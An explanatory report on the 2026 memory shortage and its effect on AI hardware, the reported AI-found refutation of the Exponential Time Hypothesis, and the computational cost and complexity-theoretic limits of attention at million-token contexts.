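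SK Hynix says this won't be enough. On 28 October 2026 its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors that he expected supply to fall short of demand through 2030. TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* relays an earlier prediction by the chairman of its parent group that the shortfall would exceed 20% until then. Both men's companies profit when buyers expect scarcity and sign early. SK Hynix also called its DRAM and HBM output "effectively sold out" through 2029, but 董 explains that this includes sales still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

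A small shortfall can have this effect on prices. In Pant's *Forecast* (2026), the research firm Gartner linked a 125% price rise in 2026 to a shortfall of only 6.3%. A cloud company with an expensive data centre under construction will pay almost anything for the last component, so prices have to rise until buyers of phones and laptops decide not to buy.

AI developers can therefore increase their memory use faster than factories increase output for a while, by taking memory from other buyers. How long they can do this depends on how much of the supply they already use. CSIS projects that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, while Gartner puts servers at 38% of DRAM bits, though the definitions may differ. Taking all the remaining memory would increase the data centres' supply by 43% if they already use 70%, or 2.6-fold if they use 38%. SK Hynix expects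 cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, so at CSIS's figure reallocation would support their growth for about a year.

### Effects on AI systems

Consumers have felt the shortage most clearly. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. Hindustan Times reports that prices rose by $100 to $500 on Apple's laptops and by 33% on a Microsoft Xbox, and that a new Motorola phone has half the storage of the model it replaced. These effects do not slow AI. If anything, they suggest that AI buyers get chips before others do. One maker of defence equipment lost its servers to a "more important order" days after hearing that they were on their way.

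Evidence of an effect on AI itself is weaker. In September 2026 Nvidia cut Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB per second, which lowers the ceiling on decode speed by 13%. For its standard eight-processor server, the listed bandwidth fell by 26% and the memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. The original target for Rubin in early 2025 was only 13 TB per second. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that the required HBM speed per connection has dropped from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second, still above the industry standard of 8. Nvidia gave no reason for the cut. It may have settled for slower memory chips to get enough of them, or it may have asked for more than the technology could deliver. AMD, its main rival, still lists 432 GB of memory and 23.3 TB per second of bandwidth for its own processor.

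The reports about memory size are more direct evidence of the shortage. Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, a processor planned for 2027, with 1 TB of HBM. It has since tested versions with 192 and 256 GB because it may not get enough HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Part of the cut may be due to a smaller chip, since Nvidia has reportedly also halved the number of processor dies. SK Hynix confirms that some customers are switching from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones to build more processors from the HBM they can get. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* relays a report that most Rubin products will keep 12 layers.

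Shorter stacks may reduce performance less than their size suggests. With 8 layers instead of 12, a Rubin would have 192 GB. In the earlier example it would serve 47 users rather than 77, but each step would read less data. If the bandwidth stayed the same, its output would fall only from about 5,100 to 4,800 tokens per second. The same number of memory layers would be enough for 50% more processors, so total output across all processors could rise by almost 40% if Nvidia could get the extra processor chips. Users with very long contexts would be worse off, because their caches would need more processors. One Nvidia customer said that memory per processor was not a top concern, and for ordinary requests this arithmetic supports that.

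Buyers of ordinary DRAM are making a similar trade. Large technology companies now order smaller memory modules to get more servers running and plan to upgrade them later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026). It also lists Amazon's AI processor rentals among the services that have become more expensive. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *Is the AI memory shortage stifling enterprise adoption?* says that providers often pass the shortage on to customers through usage caps and slower service, though he gives no measurements. Nvidia has reportedly told large customers that many AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027. If hardware otherwise delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of that improvement. However, Epoch AI's capability index has shown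 no slowdown so far.

### Using less memory

Developers can reduce the memory a model needs, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses parameters from 16 bits to three or four with minimal loss of accuracy and takes a few processor-hours for a model of 175 billion parameters. At four bits, Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 to 35 GB. The intermediate results that a model computes as it runs are harder to compress. In larger models, some of these values are about a hundred times larger than usual, and a coarse scale wide enough to include them leaves little detail for the rest. Eight bits are enough with later methods, which store the outliers separately or shift the difficulty to the parameters.

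Another way to shrink the cache is to share keys and values among heads. In the original design, every head has its own. Llama 2 7B uses this design, and its cache takes 68.7 GB for 131,000 tokens, five times the size of its parameters. In Llama 3 8B, groups of four heads share one set, which reduces the cache to 17.2 GB. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list, which makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design, at comparable or better quality. The savings from sharing and compression can't be multiplied together, because each is measured against a model that does neither.

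Combining lower precision with sharing makes the million-token example fit on a single Rubin. Storing each number in one byte halves the cache to 164 GB, and the four-bit parameters add 35 GB, for a total of 199 GB. The Rubin could then generate up to 96 tokens per second.

Operators can also move the cache to less expensive memory while nobody is using it. At the prices in the first table, 328 GB costs about $10,500 in HBM, $5,000 in ordinary DRAM and $600 in flash. A full read takes 17 milliseconds from HBM, a third of a second from DRAM and about half a minute from one flash drive. The model reads the whole cache for every token, so it could generate at most three tokens per second with the cache in DRAM. But if a user pauses, the system can move the cache to flash and copy it back later, which avoids processing a million tokens again. UA.News reports that demand for flash is growing partly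 because of this kind of reuse, so some of the demand for HBM shifts to another product in short supply.

Most of these savings are already in use. Sharing among heads is standard in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and Rubin's advertised speed assumes four-bit numbers. SK Hynix's customers still want more than twice what it can supply. So far, developers have used the memory they saved for longer contexts and more users. Further compression would relieve the shortage only if they stopped doing so.

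### The case for another boom and bust

Memory shortages have a long history of ending in gluts, because high prices lead makers to build factories at the same time and flood the market a few years later. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, during the last downturn. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned an operating profit of 83 trillion won on revenue of 105 trillion won, or $78.3 billion as converted in Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Margins of 80% give every maker a strong reason to expand.

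Some of the demand may also be inflated. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by the technology chief of the broker EXANTE, argues that companies facing a shortage sensibly ask for more than they need. British data centre projects, for example, have applied for far more grid capacity than anyone is likely to build. He adds that more efficient models could reduce the need for memory before a new factory opens. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also names overcapacity as a risk. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says that manufacturers are reluctant to build because they fear another collapse, and that this prolongs the shortage.

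Memory buyers now make firmer commitments than they did under earlier supply deals, which were often informal. The new contracts run for up to five years, and customers prepay 25–30% of the cost or help to pay for factories. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that such agreements will soften the market's usual swings. SK Hynix also says that new factories add less memory output than they used to, because HBM takes more steps to make and each new generation of chips is harder to shrink.

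Prepayment makes it harder to order memory that nobody needs. But it doesn't create demand for AI, and the contracts leave almost half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 uncovered. If AI companies cut their spending around 2028, as the new plants open, a price collapse looks more likely than not. Memory would then stop limiting AI growth, at least until spending recovered, and the developers still in business could buy it cheaply.

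## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its reported refutation in October 2026

Buying more memory doesn't help with a calculation that needs more steps than any machine could carry out. Such a calculation needs a faster algorithm, if one exists. For 27 years, much of the accepted answer about whether such algorithms exist rested on a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns how long any program needs to solve a certain logic problem. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the conjecture.

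### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. In a polynomial-time algorithm, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. In an exponential-time algorithm, adding one to n multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ. The table gives running times on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

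| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the last column. A computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large if the algorithm takes n³ steps, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, n can grow only by 10, for example from 50 to 60. Even if computing power grew tenfold every year, the largest n that a 2ⁿ algorithm could handle would grow by only three or four a year.

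### 3-SAT, P and NP

The logic problem behind ETH is 3-SAT. Here is a small example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or not C)

Each letter is a variable that can be true or false, and each bracket is a clause with at most three variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. In this example, setting A to true and B and C to false works. Each clause here rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments (the first rules out "all false"), so four solutions remain. Adding the four other clauses of this kind would leave no solution.

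Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so 100 variables have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ (Infobae, *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática*, 2026). Before October 2026, the best algorithms skipped most of these and needed at most about 1.3ⁿ steps for n variables. That cuts the time for 100 variables to a few minutes, but the time still grows exponentially, and 300 variables could take 5 × 10¹⁷ years.

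Checking a proposed solution is easy, because a program only has to read through the formula once. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, though Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect they differ. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

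### ETH, SETH and the limits of any reasoner

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial algorithm, but it could still have one that takes, say, 2^√n steps, or about a thousand for 100 variables. ETH rules this out too. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, states it roughly as the claim that, for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps.

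The Strong ETH (SETH) is the conjecture that as the permitted clause length in a formula grows, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ, so that no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment. If ETH is false, SETH is also false.

Both conjectures cover every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, so researchers read them as limits on any reasoner, however intelligent. An AI system is a program, so any reasoning it does about a formula is part of an algorithm and takes computing steps. If ETH were true, a superintelligent program might discover the best algorithm sooner than people would, but even that algorithm would take exponential time on the hardest formulas.

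Theorists extended this limit to other problems through reductions, which are fast procedures that translate any 3-SAT formula into another kind of problem, such as a question about a network. A fast way to answer the network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which ETH rules out. Theorists used SETH to derive similar limits for problems that computers solve every day, such as finding the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps for texts of length n, and *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)* proved that no algorithm can lower the exponent below 2 if SETH is true.

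The Boston Globe left out the condition in brackets in its headline, "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist." Piotr Indyk, who co-authored the theorem, agreed in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that the headline left a lot to be desired, but wrote that he and most of the people he had asked believed SETH. Nobody had proved it. A proof would have to cover all possible algorithms, which is where attempts tend to fail. When a journal published a claimed proof that satisfiability requires something close to exhaustive search, Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that it rested on an unwarranted assumption about what every algorithm must do.

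### The two algorithms of October 2026

OpenAI said that its model, which it had not released, found the proof on 16 October. Anthropic published a nearly identical one hours after OpenAI's announcement and gave the same date of discovery, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both proofs consist of an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions, which also answers whether it has any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

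2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent, and the logarithms can be to base 2. Without that constant, the exponent is n divided by (√log n / log log n). This divisor grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c greater than zero, which would be enough to refute ETH. But the divisor grows extremely slowly. When n is 2^256, log n is 256, its square root is 16 and log log n is 8, so the divisor is only 2. When n is 2^65,536, the divisor is 16.

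Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's algorithm works. In rough outline, it has four steps.

1. It spreads the formula over K parts and gives each part a table of numbers.
2. Every two parts share a string of bits on which they have to agree. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible strings, and each term of the sum multiplies one entry from every table.
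3. The algorithm takes a batch of these agreement tests and rewrites it as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. The result is exactly the same, but each term is cheap to calculate in an order of its own.
4. Within each term, it merges groups of parts. This leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and the algorithm starts again on that.

The square root in the running time comes from repetition. One more round lets the algorithm handle K² parts instead of K, which doubles log K. In the best version of the third step, each round also divides the exponent by √2, so the total saving grows like the square root of log K. The log log n appears because the algorithm must first break formulas with many clauses into sparser ones.

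### The machine check and the human review

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

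A Lean check can't establish whether the statement in the Lean file means what the paper claims. Anthropic gave this warning about its own later proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement for OpenAI's October proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker running time than the paper's, which is still enough to refute ETH.

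Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long publicly doubted ETH. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The arrangement has critics, and a day before the announcement a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others.

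Experts had not yet reached a verdict on 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and in early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still treated the results as claims. Cook (2026) accepted the result within a day in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Brunner and colleagues build on it without reservation. But Molter writes "if the reported bounds hold", and Szeider declines to judge the proof. The refutation is probably correct, since two companies report separate proofs and Lean accepted both, but no published human review confirms it.

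### Results that lose their premise

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV. The reductions in these papers remain valid, but they no longer rule out a fast algorithm, nor do they show that one exists. For example, nobody has found a much faster way to compute edit distance since October, but the main reason for thinking that none exists is gone. The same applies to SETH-based lower bounds for attention in language models.

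In at least one case, a faster algorithm has already followed. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or deleting at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen had conjectured that some algorithm solves it with an exponent that grows more slowly than k. ETH implied that the conjecture was false, and the best previous algorithm took about 1.62^k steps. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to prove the conjecture. The new method is no faster than the old one on networks of practical size, because one of its constants exceeds 2^6000.

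### Results that survive

P versus NP remains open. The new algorithms take less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time, so they do not settle it. On 23 November both companies also published proofs that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with polynomials, are different, but these do not settle it either. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ may not be far off.

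Many of the lower bounds also survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, propose to base them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. This hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose exponent saves a fixed power of the input length, such as n^0.99 in place of n. The new algorithms save less, because their divisor depends only on logarithms, and any fixed power, however small, eventually outgrows it.

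How much of a bound survives depends on the reduction. If the reduction translates a formula into a problem of about the same size, ETH used to rule out every exponent that grows more slowly than n, and the older Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.99. Some reductions square the size, such as the one for finding a round trip through every junction of a map whose roads don't cross. There, ETH ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than n^0.5, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues therefore object to a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

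The Satisfiability Hypothesis does not recover bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor. Suppose a network has k rows of k points, and the task is to pick one point from each row so that every pair is linked. There are k^k choices, or 2^(k log k). ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than trying them all, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out one that takes 2^k steps. Szeider proposes assuming the old bound for this problem, and Molter recovers several other bounds from a different assumption. All of these replacements are conjectures, as ETH was, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker ones to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is false.

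### How large a formula has to be

The running times describe what happens as n grows without limit. The crossover point, the size at which the new algorithm starts to beat the best old ones, matters more for practical use. Majdoddin improves Anthropic's algorithm to lower its crossover point, then calculates that point. The table combines Majdoddin's results with Szeider's for OpenAI's paper, which contains two versions of the algorithm. Szeider's figures are the sizes below which OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment, so the real crossover points are higher.

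| Algorithm | Formulas | No gain below |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, improved | as many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Any "grid" algorithm | all 3-SAT | 2^6000 variables |
| OpenAI's, appendix version | all 3-SAT | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | all 3-SAT | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
| OpenAI's, main version | all 3-SAT | 2^(10.9 billion) variables |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or 2^266. The second row's 2^6000 is about 10^1806, so if every atom could store one variable, writing down such a formula would take about 10^1726 universes. Even the smallest figure in the table is about 10⁴⁶ times the number of atoms.

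The second row is the most informative because it applies to all grid algorithms, including ones nobody has written. These algorithms arrange the parts in a rectangle and merge them by rows and columns, as Anthropic's does. To beat the old methods on general 3-SAT, they need an exponent per shared bit on the order of one ten-thousandth of its value for exhaustive search. Majdoddin proves that with K parts the exponent can't fall below 1/log K, so log K has to be in the thousands, which puts K around 2^6000. A formula with that many parts has to be at least that large, and better constants would not help.

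This result assumes Anthropic's way of translating a formula into parts. The calculation counts only the largest term in the running time, and including the rest would push the crossover higher. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the family, and Majdoddin estimates that its crossover would stay near 2^370,000 even with improvements he could not prove. His proof leaves out more complicated ways of rewriting the agreement tests, which no known algorithm uses. He argues that a practical algorithm would need them, but that they would not be enough by themselves. Majdoddin wrote the paper alone, using Anthropic's Claude models, within days of the announcement. Another researcher, Tulsyan, independently obtained one of the paper's figures for the original algorithm.

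The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which theorists relied on for 27 years, is probably false, and AI models appear to have found the refutation. ETH was a conjecture rather than a proven limit, and similar conjectures cited as limits to AI may fail too. Even so, every formula that a computer could ever store is as hard as it was before, so the refutation need not speed anything up. In an AFP interview in The Standard, Impagliazzo said that there would be no immediate consequences for almost all people and no present threat to security, though later improvements might require stronger encryption. Williams was more hopeful and thought much more efficient computing might be possible in many areas.

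### Worst cases and typical cases

ETH concerns the hardest formulas of each size, so an algorithm beats its bound only if it is fast on all of them. Most formulas that people want to solve are much easier. The best older algorithms might take 5 × 10¹⁷ years on the hardest formulas with 300 variables, but a modern program called a SAT solver usually solves a randomly generated formula of that size in seconds. Chip designers use SAT solvers to compare circuits, with formulas that can have millions of variables.

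A solver picks a value for one variable and works out the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the solver finds the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. One such clause can eliminate an enormous number of assignments. This works well when a formula has structure, as formulas derived from circuits do, because the same few conflicts recur.

Solvers still fail on some formulas of moderate size. Finding the key of a modern cipher is a satisfiability problem that nobody can solve, although its formula is much smaller than many that solvers handle. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in almost every instance, which ETH would not have guaranteed even if it were true. According to Quanta Magazine, how often hard problems produce hard instances is an open question.

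Many practical tasks don't need a perfect answer either. Eurasia Review describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, a problem as hard in the worst case as 3-SAT. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, which a delivery company could have used immediately. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01%. They didn't prove that his route was the shortest until May 2004, and the whole calculation took the equivalent of 85 years on a single computer.

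## The cost of attention when a model reads a million tokens

Attention is a far easier problem than 3-SAT. A language model compares each token in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. This growth is polynomial, and computers can handle it for quite long texts. But a million tokens make half a trillion pairs, and a large model processes all of them thousands of times. Theorists had proved, assuming SETH, that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every input. The disproof of SETH in October 2026 reopened that question.

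### How attention works

For each token, the model computes a key and a value, which go into the KV cache, and a query, which is a list of numbers it compares with the keys. It processes the newest token in four steps.

1. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token.
2. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive and exaggerates the differences.
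3. It divides each result by their total. The resulting weights add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds them all up.

As a formula, with query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ:

output = Σ e^(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(q·kⱼ)

Suppose three tokens score 3, 1 and 0. Step 2 turns these scores into 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and step 3 turns those into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 12, close to the best match's value of 10. Steps 2 and 3 together are called softmax.

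A model computes attention in many heads at once and repeats this in every layer. The procedure does not identify in advance which earlier tokens will score highly, so the model calculates every score.

### The operation count

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of width 8,192, the shape of Llama 3 70B. The width is the total size of all the heads in a layer, here 64 heads of 128 numbers each. For each earlier token, a layer does one multiplication and one addition per unit of width to get the scores, and the same again for the weighted sum. The attention work for one new token is therefore

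4 × layers × width × context length ≈ 2.6 million FLOP × context length

Each parameter requires two FLOP per token, for a total of 140 billion FLOP per token, however long the text is. Attention takes the same amount at a context of about 53,000 tokens and 19 times as much at a million.

Reading a whole document takes less computation than that ratio suggests, because early tokens have few others before them and the average token has only half the document before it.

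| Document length | Work on parameters (FLOP) | Work on attention (FLOP) | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 48% |
| 1 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 90% |
| 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 99% |

At Rubin's advertised speed for four-bit numbers, one processor would need about 29 seconds to read the million-token document, or under 3 seconds without the attention computation. Real systems take longer because no processor runs at its advertised peak and attention usually needs more precise numbers. Ten million tokens would take at least 45 minutes.

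Once the model starts to write, each new token needs only one pass over the earlier ones, so the work per token grows in proportion to the context. At a million tokens, Rubin would need about 0.06 milliseconds for this arithmetic, far less than the 17 milliseconds it needs to read the KV cache. Sharing keys and values among heads shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce the number of operations, because each head still scores its own queries.

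### What theorists proved under SETH

Attention takes n queries, n keys and n values and outputs n lists of numbers. Only the table of scores in between has n² entries, so an algorithm that never wrote out that table might be much faster. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, were the first to prove a limit on such algorithms. They showed that, if SETH is true, no algorithm that is right on every input can run in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2.

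Their proof starts from the orthogonal vectors problem. Suppose there are two lists of n people, and each person has a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each day they are busy. The task is to decide whether some person on the first list and some person on the second are never busy on the same day. The obvious method checks all n² pairs. Duman Keles and colleagues turn this into a related question, whether any pair shares at least t ones, and then use attention to answer it. The simplest version of the argument, which omits the division in step 3, runs as follows.

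1. Use the first list as queries. Multiply the second list by a constant C and use it as keys, each with the value 1.
2. The output for each query is now a sum of n terms of the form e^(C × shared ones).
3. If no pair shares t ones, the sum is at most n × e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, the sum is at least e^(Ct).
4. With C = 2 ln n, the second number is n times as large as the first, so a glance at the n outputs settles the question.

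An attention algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem about as quickly, which SETH rules out. The full proof covers softmax attention, even when each output may be wrong by any fixed percentage below 100. It requires the head size to grow faster than log n and uses very large numbers in the queries and keys.

In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Song found how large those numbers have to be. They took a head size proportional to log n and allowed an absolute error of 1 over a fixed power of n. If all entries are well below √log n, their algorithm finishes in nearly n steps. It replaces the exponential function with a polynomial, which lets it split the huge table into two narrow ones. If entries reach the order of √log n, no algorithm can lower the exponent below 2, again assuming SETH.

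In Alman and Song's setting, entries of size at most B give scores between −B² and B², so no token can get a weight above e^(2B²)/n. When B is well below the √log n threshold, that limit approaches zero as n grows. The fast algorithm therefore covers only cases where attention spreads its weight over many tokens. Copying a name or looking up a number requires concentrating weight on one token, which these cases rule out. *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues) reports that entries in real models are rarely well below that threshold.

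These bounds still left room for fast approximation. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) points out that Alman and Song's theorem did not exclude even a fast algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which is exact for practical purposes. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers ½ is off by at most ½. The paper proves that, under SETH and the same conditions on head size and entries, no algorithm with an exponent below 2 can guarantee a smaller error.

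Attention can be computed in far fewer steps when the heads are very small. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps for any fixed head size d, however large the entries are. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) improves this to nearly n steps for heads of two or three numbers and n^(4/3) for four or five. The advantage shrinks quickly as heads grow. At a head size of 128, its exponent is 1.97, which would reduce the steps by a factor of 1.5 at a million tokens, and the logarithmic factors omitted from the formula would more than cancel that saving.

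### The lower bounds after October 2026

SETH implies that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard. Suppose we split the N variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) possible assignments. For each assignment, we write a row of zeros and ones, where the ones mark the clauses it fails to satisfy. If a row from one half shares no ones with a row from the other, the two assignments together satisfy every clause, so a fast search for such a pair would give a fast SAT algorithm. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which says that checking all pairs is essentially the best possible method, could be true even if SETH is false, because a fast SAT algorithm gives no way to search arbitrary lists.

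*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), written after the two refutations of SETH, confirms that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis remains open and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to break it. The bound of Duman Keles and colleagues still holds under that hypothesis because their proof goes through orthogonal vectors, and Huang and Chen list it among the results that rest on the hypothesis. The later bounds of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues, who published a month before the refutations, are less secure. Both derive from a theorem about finding close pairs of vectors, which the two papers state under SETH, so their stated premise has been refuted. The bounds would hold under the orthogonal vectors hypothesis if the theorem also follows from it.

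It is unclear how far to trust the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, because a similar conjecture was refuted the same month. That conjecture held that deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. According to Chukhin, the new algorithm takes n^1.9992, which saves about 1% at a million numbers, assuming the algorithm is no slower in other respects. A comparable result for orthogonal vectors would refute the premise of the attention bound that still stands, but existing models would need as much computation as before.

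Chukhin proves the hypothesis, with no assumptions, for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, provided the vectors are long enough. Ordinary programs are more powerful than such circuits, so this falls well short of a general proof. The hypothesis can also be based on other assumptions. In *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, Zhou (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new conjecture about a special family of formulas. Brunner and colleagues note that a variant of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open, and the splitting argument above also works for that variant.

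### FlashAttention and sparse attention

All these theorems concern exponents and worst cases. They allow an algorithm to be a thousand times faster, as long as its work still grows with n², and they allow much larger gains on inputs from real text.

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention without storing the whole table of scores. The plain method writes that table to memory, and for a million tokens at two bytes per score, one head's table would take 2 TB, seven times the memory of a Rubin GPU. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks small enough to fit in on-chip memory. For each query it keeps a running total of the weights and a running weighted sum of the values, updates both after every block, and discards the block. It also tracks the highest score so far and rescales the totals when a higher one appears, because e to the power of a large score would overflow. Memory use now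 grows in proportion to n, and the processor spends much less time waiting for data, but the number of operations remains quadratic. The result is the same apart from rounding, which helps to explain why other methods are judged against it.

Sparse attention skips most of the pairs. The simplest kind is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to, say, the 4,096 before it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, attention would then take 8% as much computation as the parameters at any context length. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, moving up to one window per layer, but 80 layers reach back only about 328,000 tokens, so roughly the first 672,000 tokens of a million-token document could not influence the last one. Sliding-window attention takes time proportional to the number of tokens times the window size. Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, for a version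 without the softmax division, this can't be much improved either, under SETH.

A more flexible kind of sparse attention selects tokens by content. A small scoring network ranks all earlier tokens, and full attention then covers only the top few thousand. This works well if a few tokens carry most of the attention weight. The network still scores every pair of tokens, so the computation remains quadratic, but with a much smaller constant. With one scoring head of 128 numbers per layer and 2,048 selected tokens, attention in the example model at a million tokens would take 18% as much computation as the parameters, compared with 19 times as much for full attention.

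Haverbeck and colleagues studied whether an index could avoid the ranking. They considered a system that may take any polynomial amount of time to organise its KV cache before the first question arrives. Under SETH, even this system can't guarantee to find a small set of keys with a fixed share of the weight in much less than n steps per new token, so every fast selection method will miss the important tokens on some inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether such inputs occur in practice.

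### Linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

Linear attention changes the formula so the calculation can be done in a different order. If the weight is the product q·k, without the exponential, the model can add up the products of keys and values once, in a table of 128 by 128 numbers per head, and multiply each new query by that table. The work per token then doesn't depend on the length of the text, and in the example model it is about 0.2% of the work on the parameters.

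What this loses is sharpness. For one token to get half the total weight when all others score zero, it needs a score of ln n, which is 13.8 for a million tokens. The exponential turns 13.8 into roughly a million. Without it the token's weight is 13.8 times that of any other, which is nothing against a million competitors. Duman Keles and colleagues show how to get closer, by approximating the exponential with the first few terms of its Taylor series:

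e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

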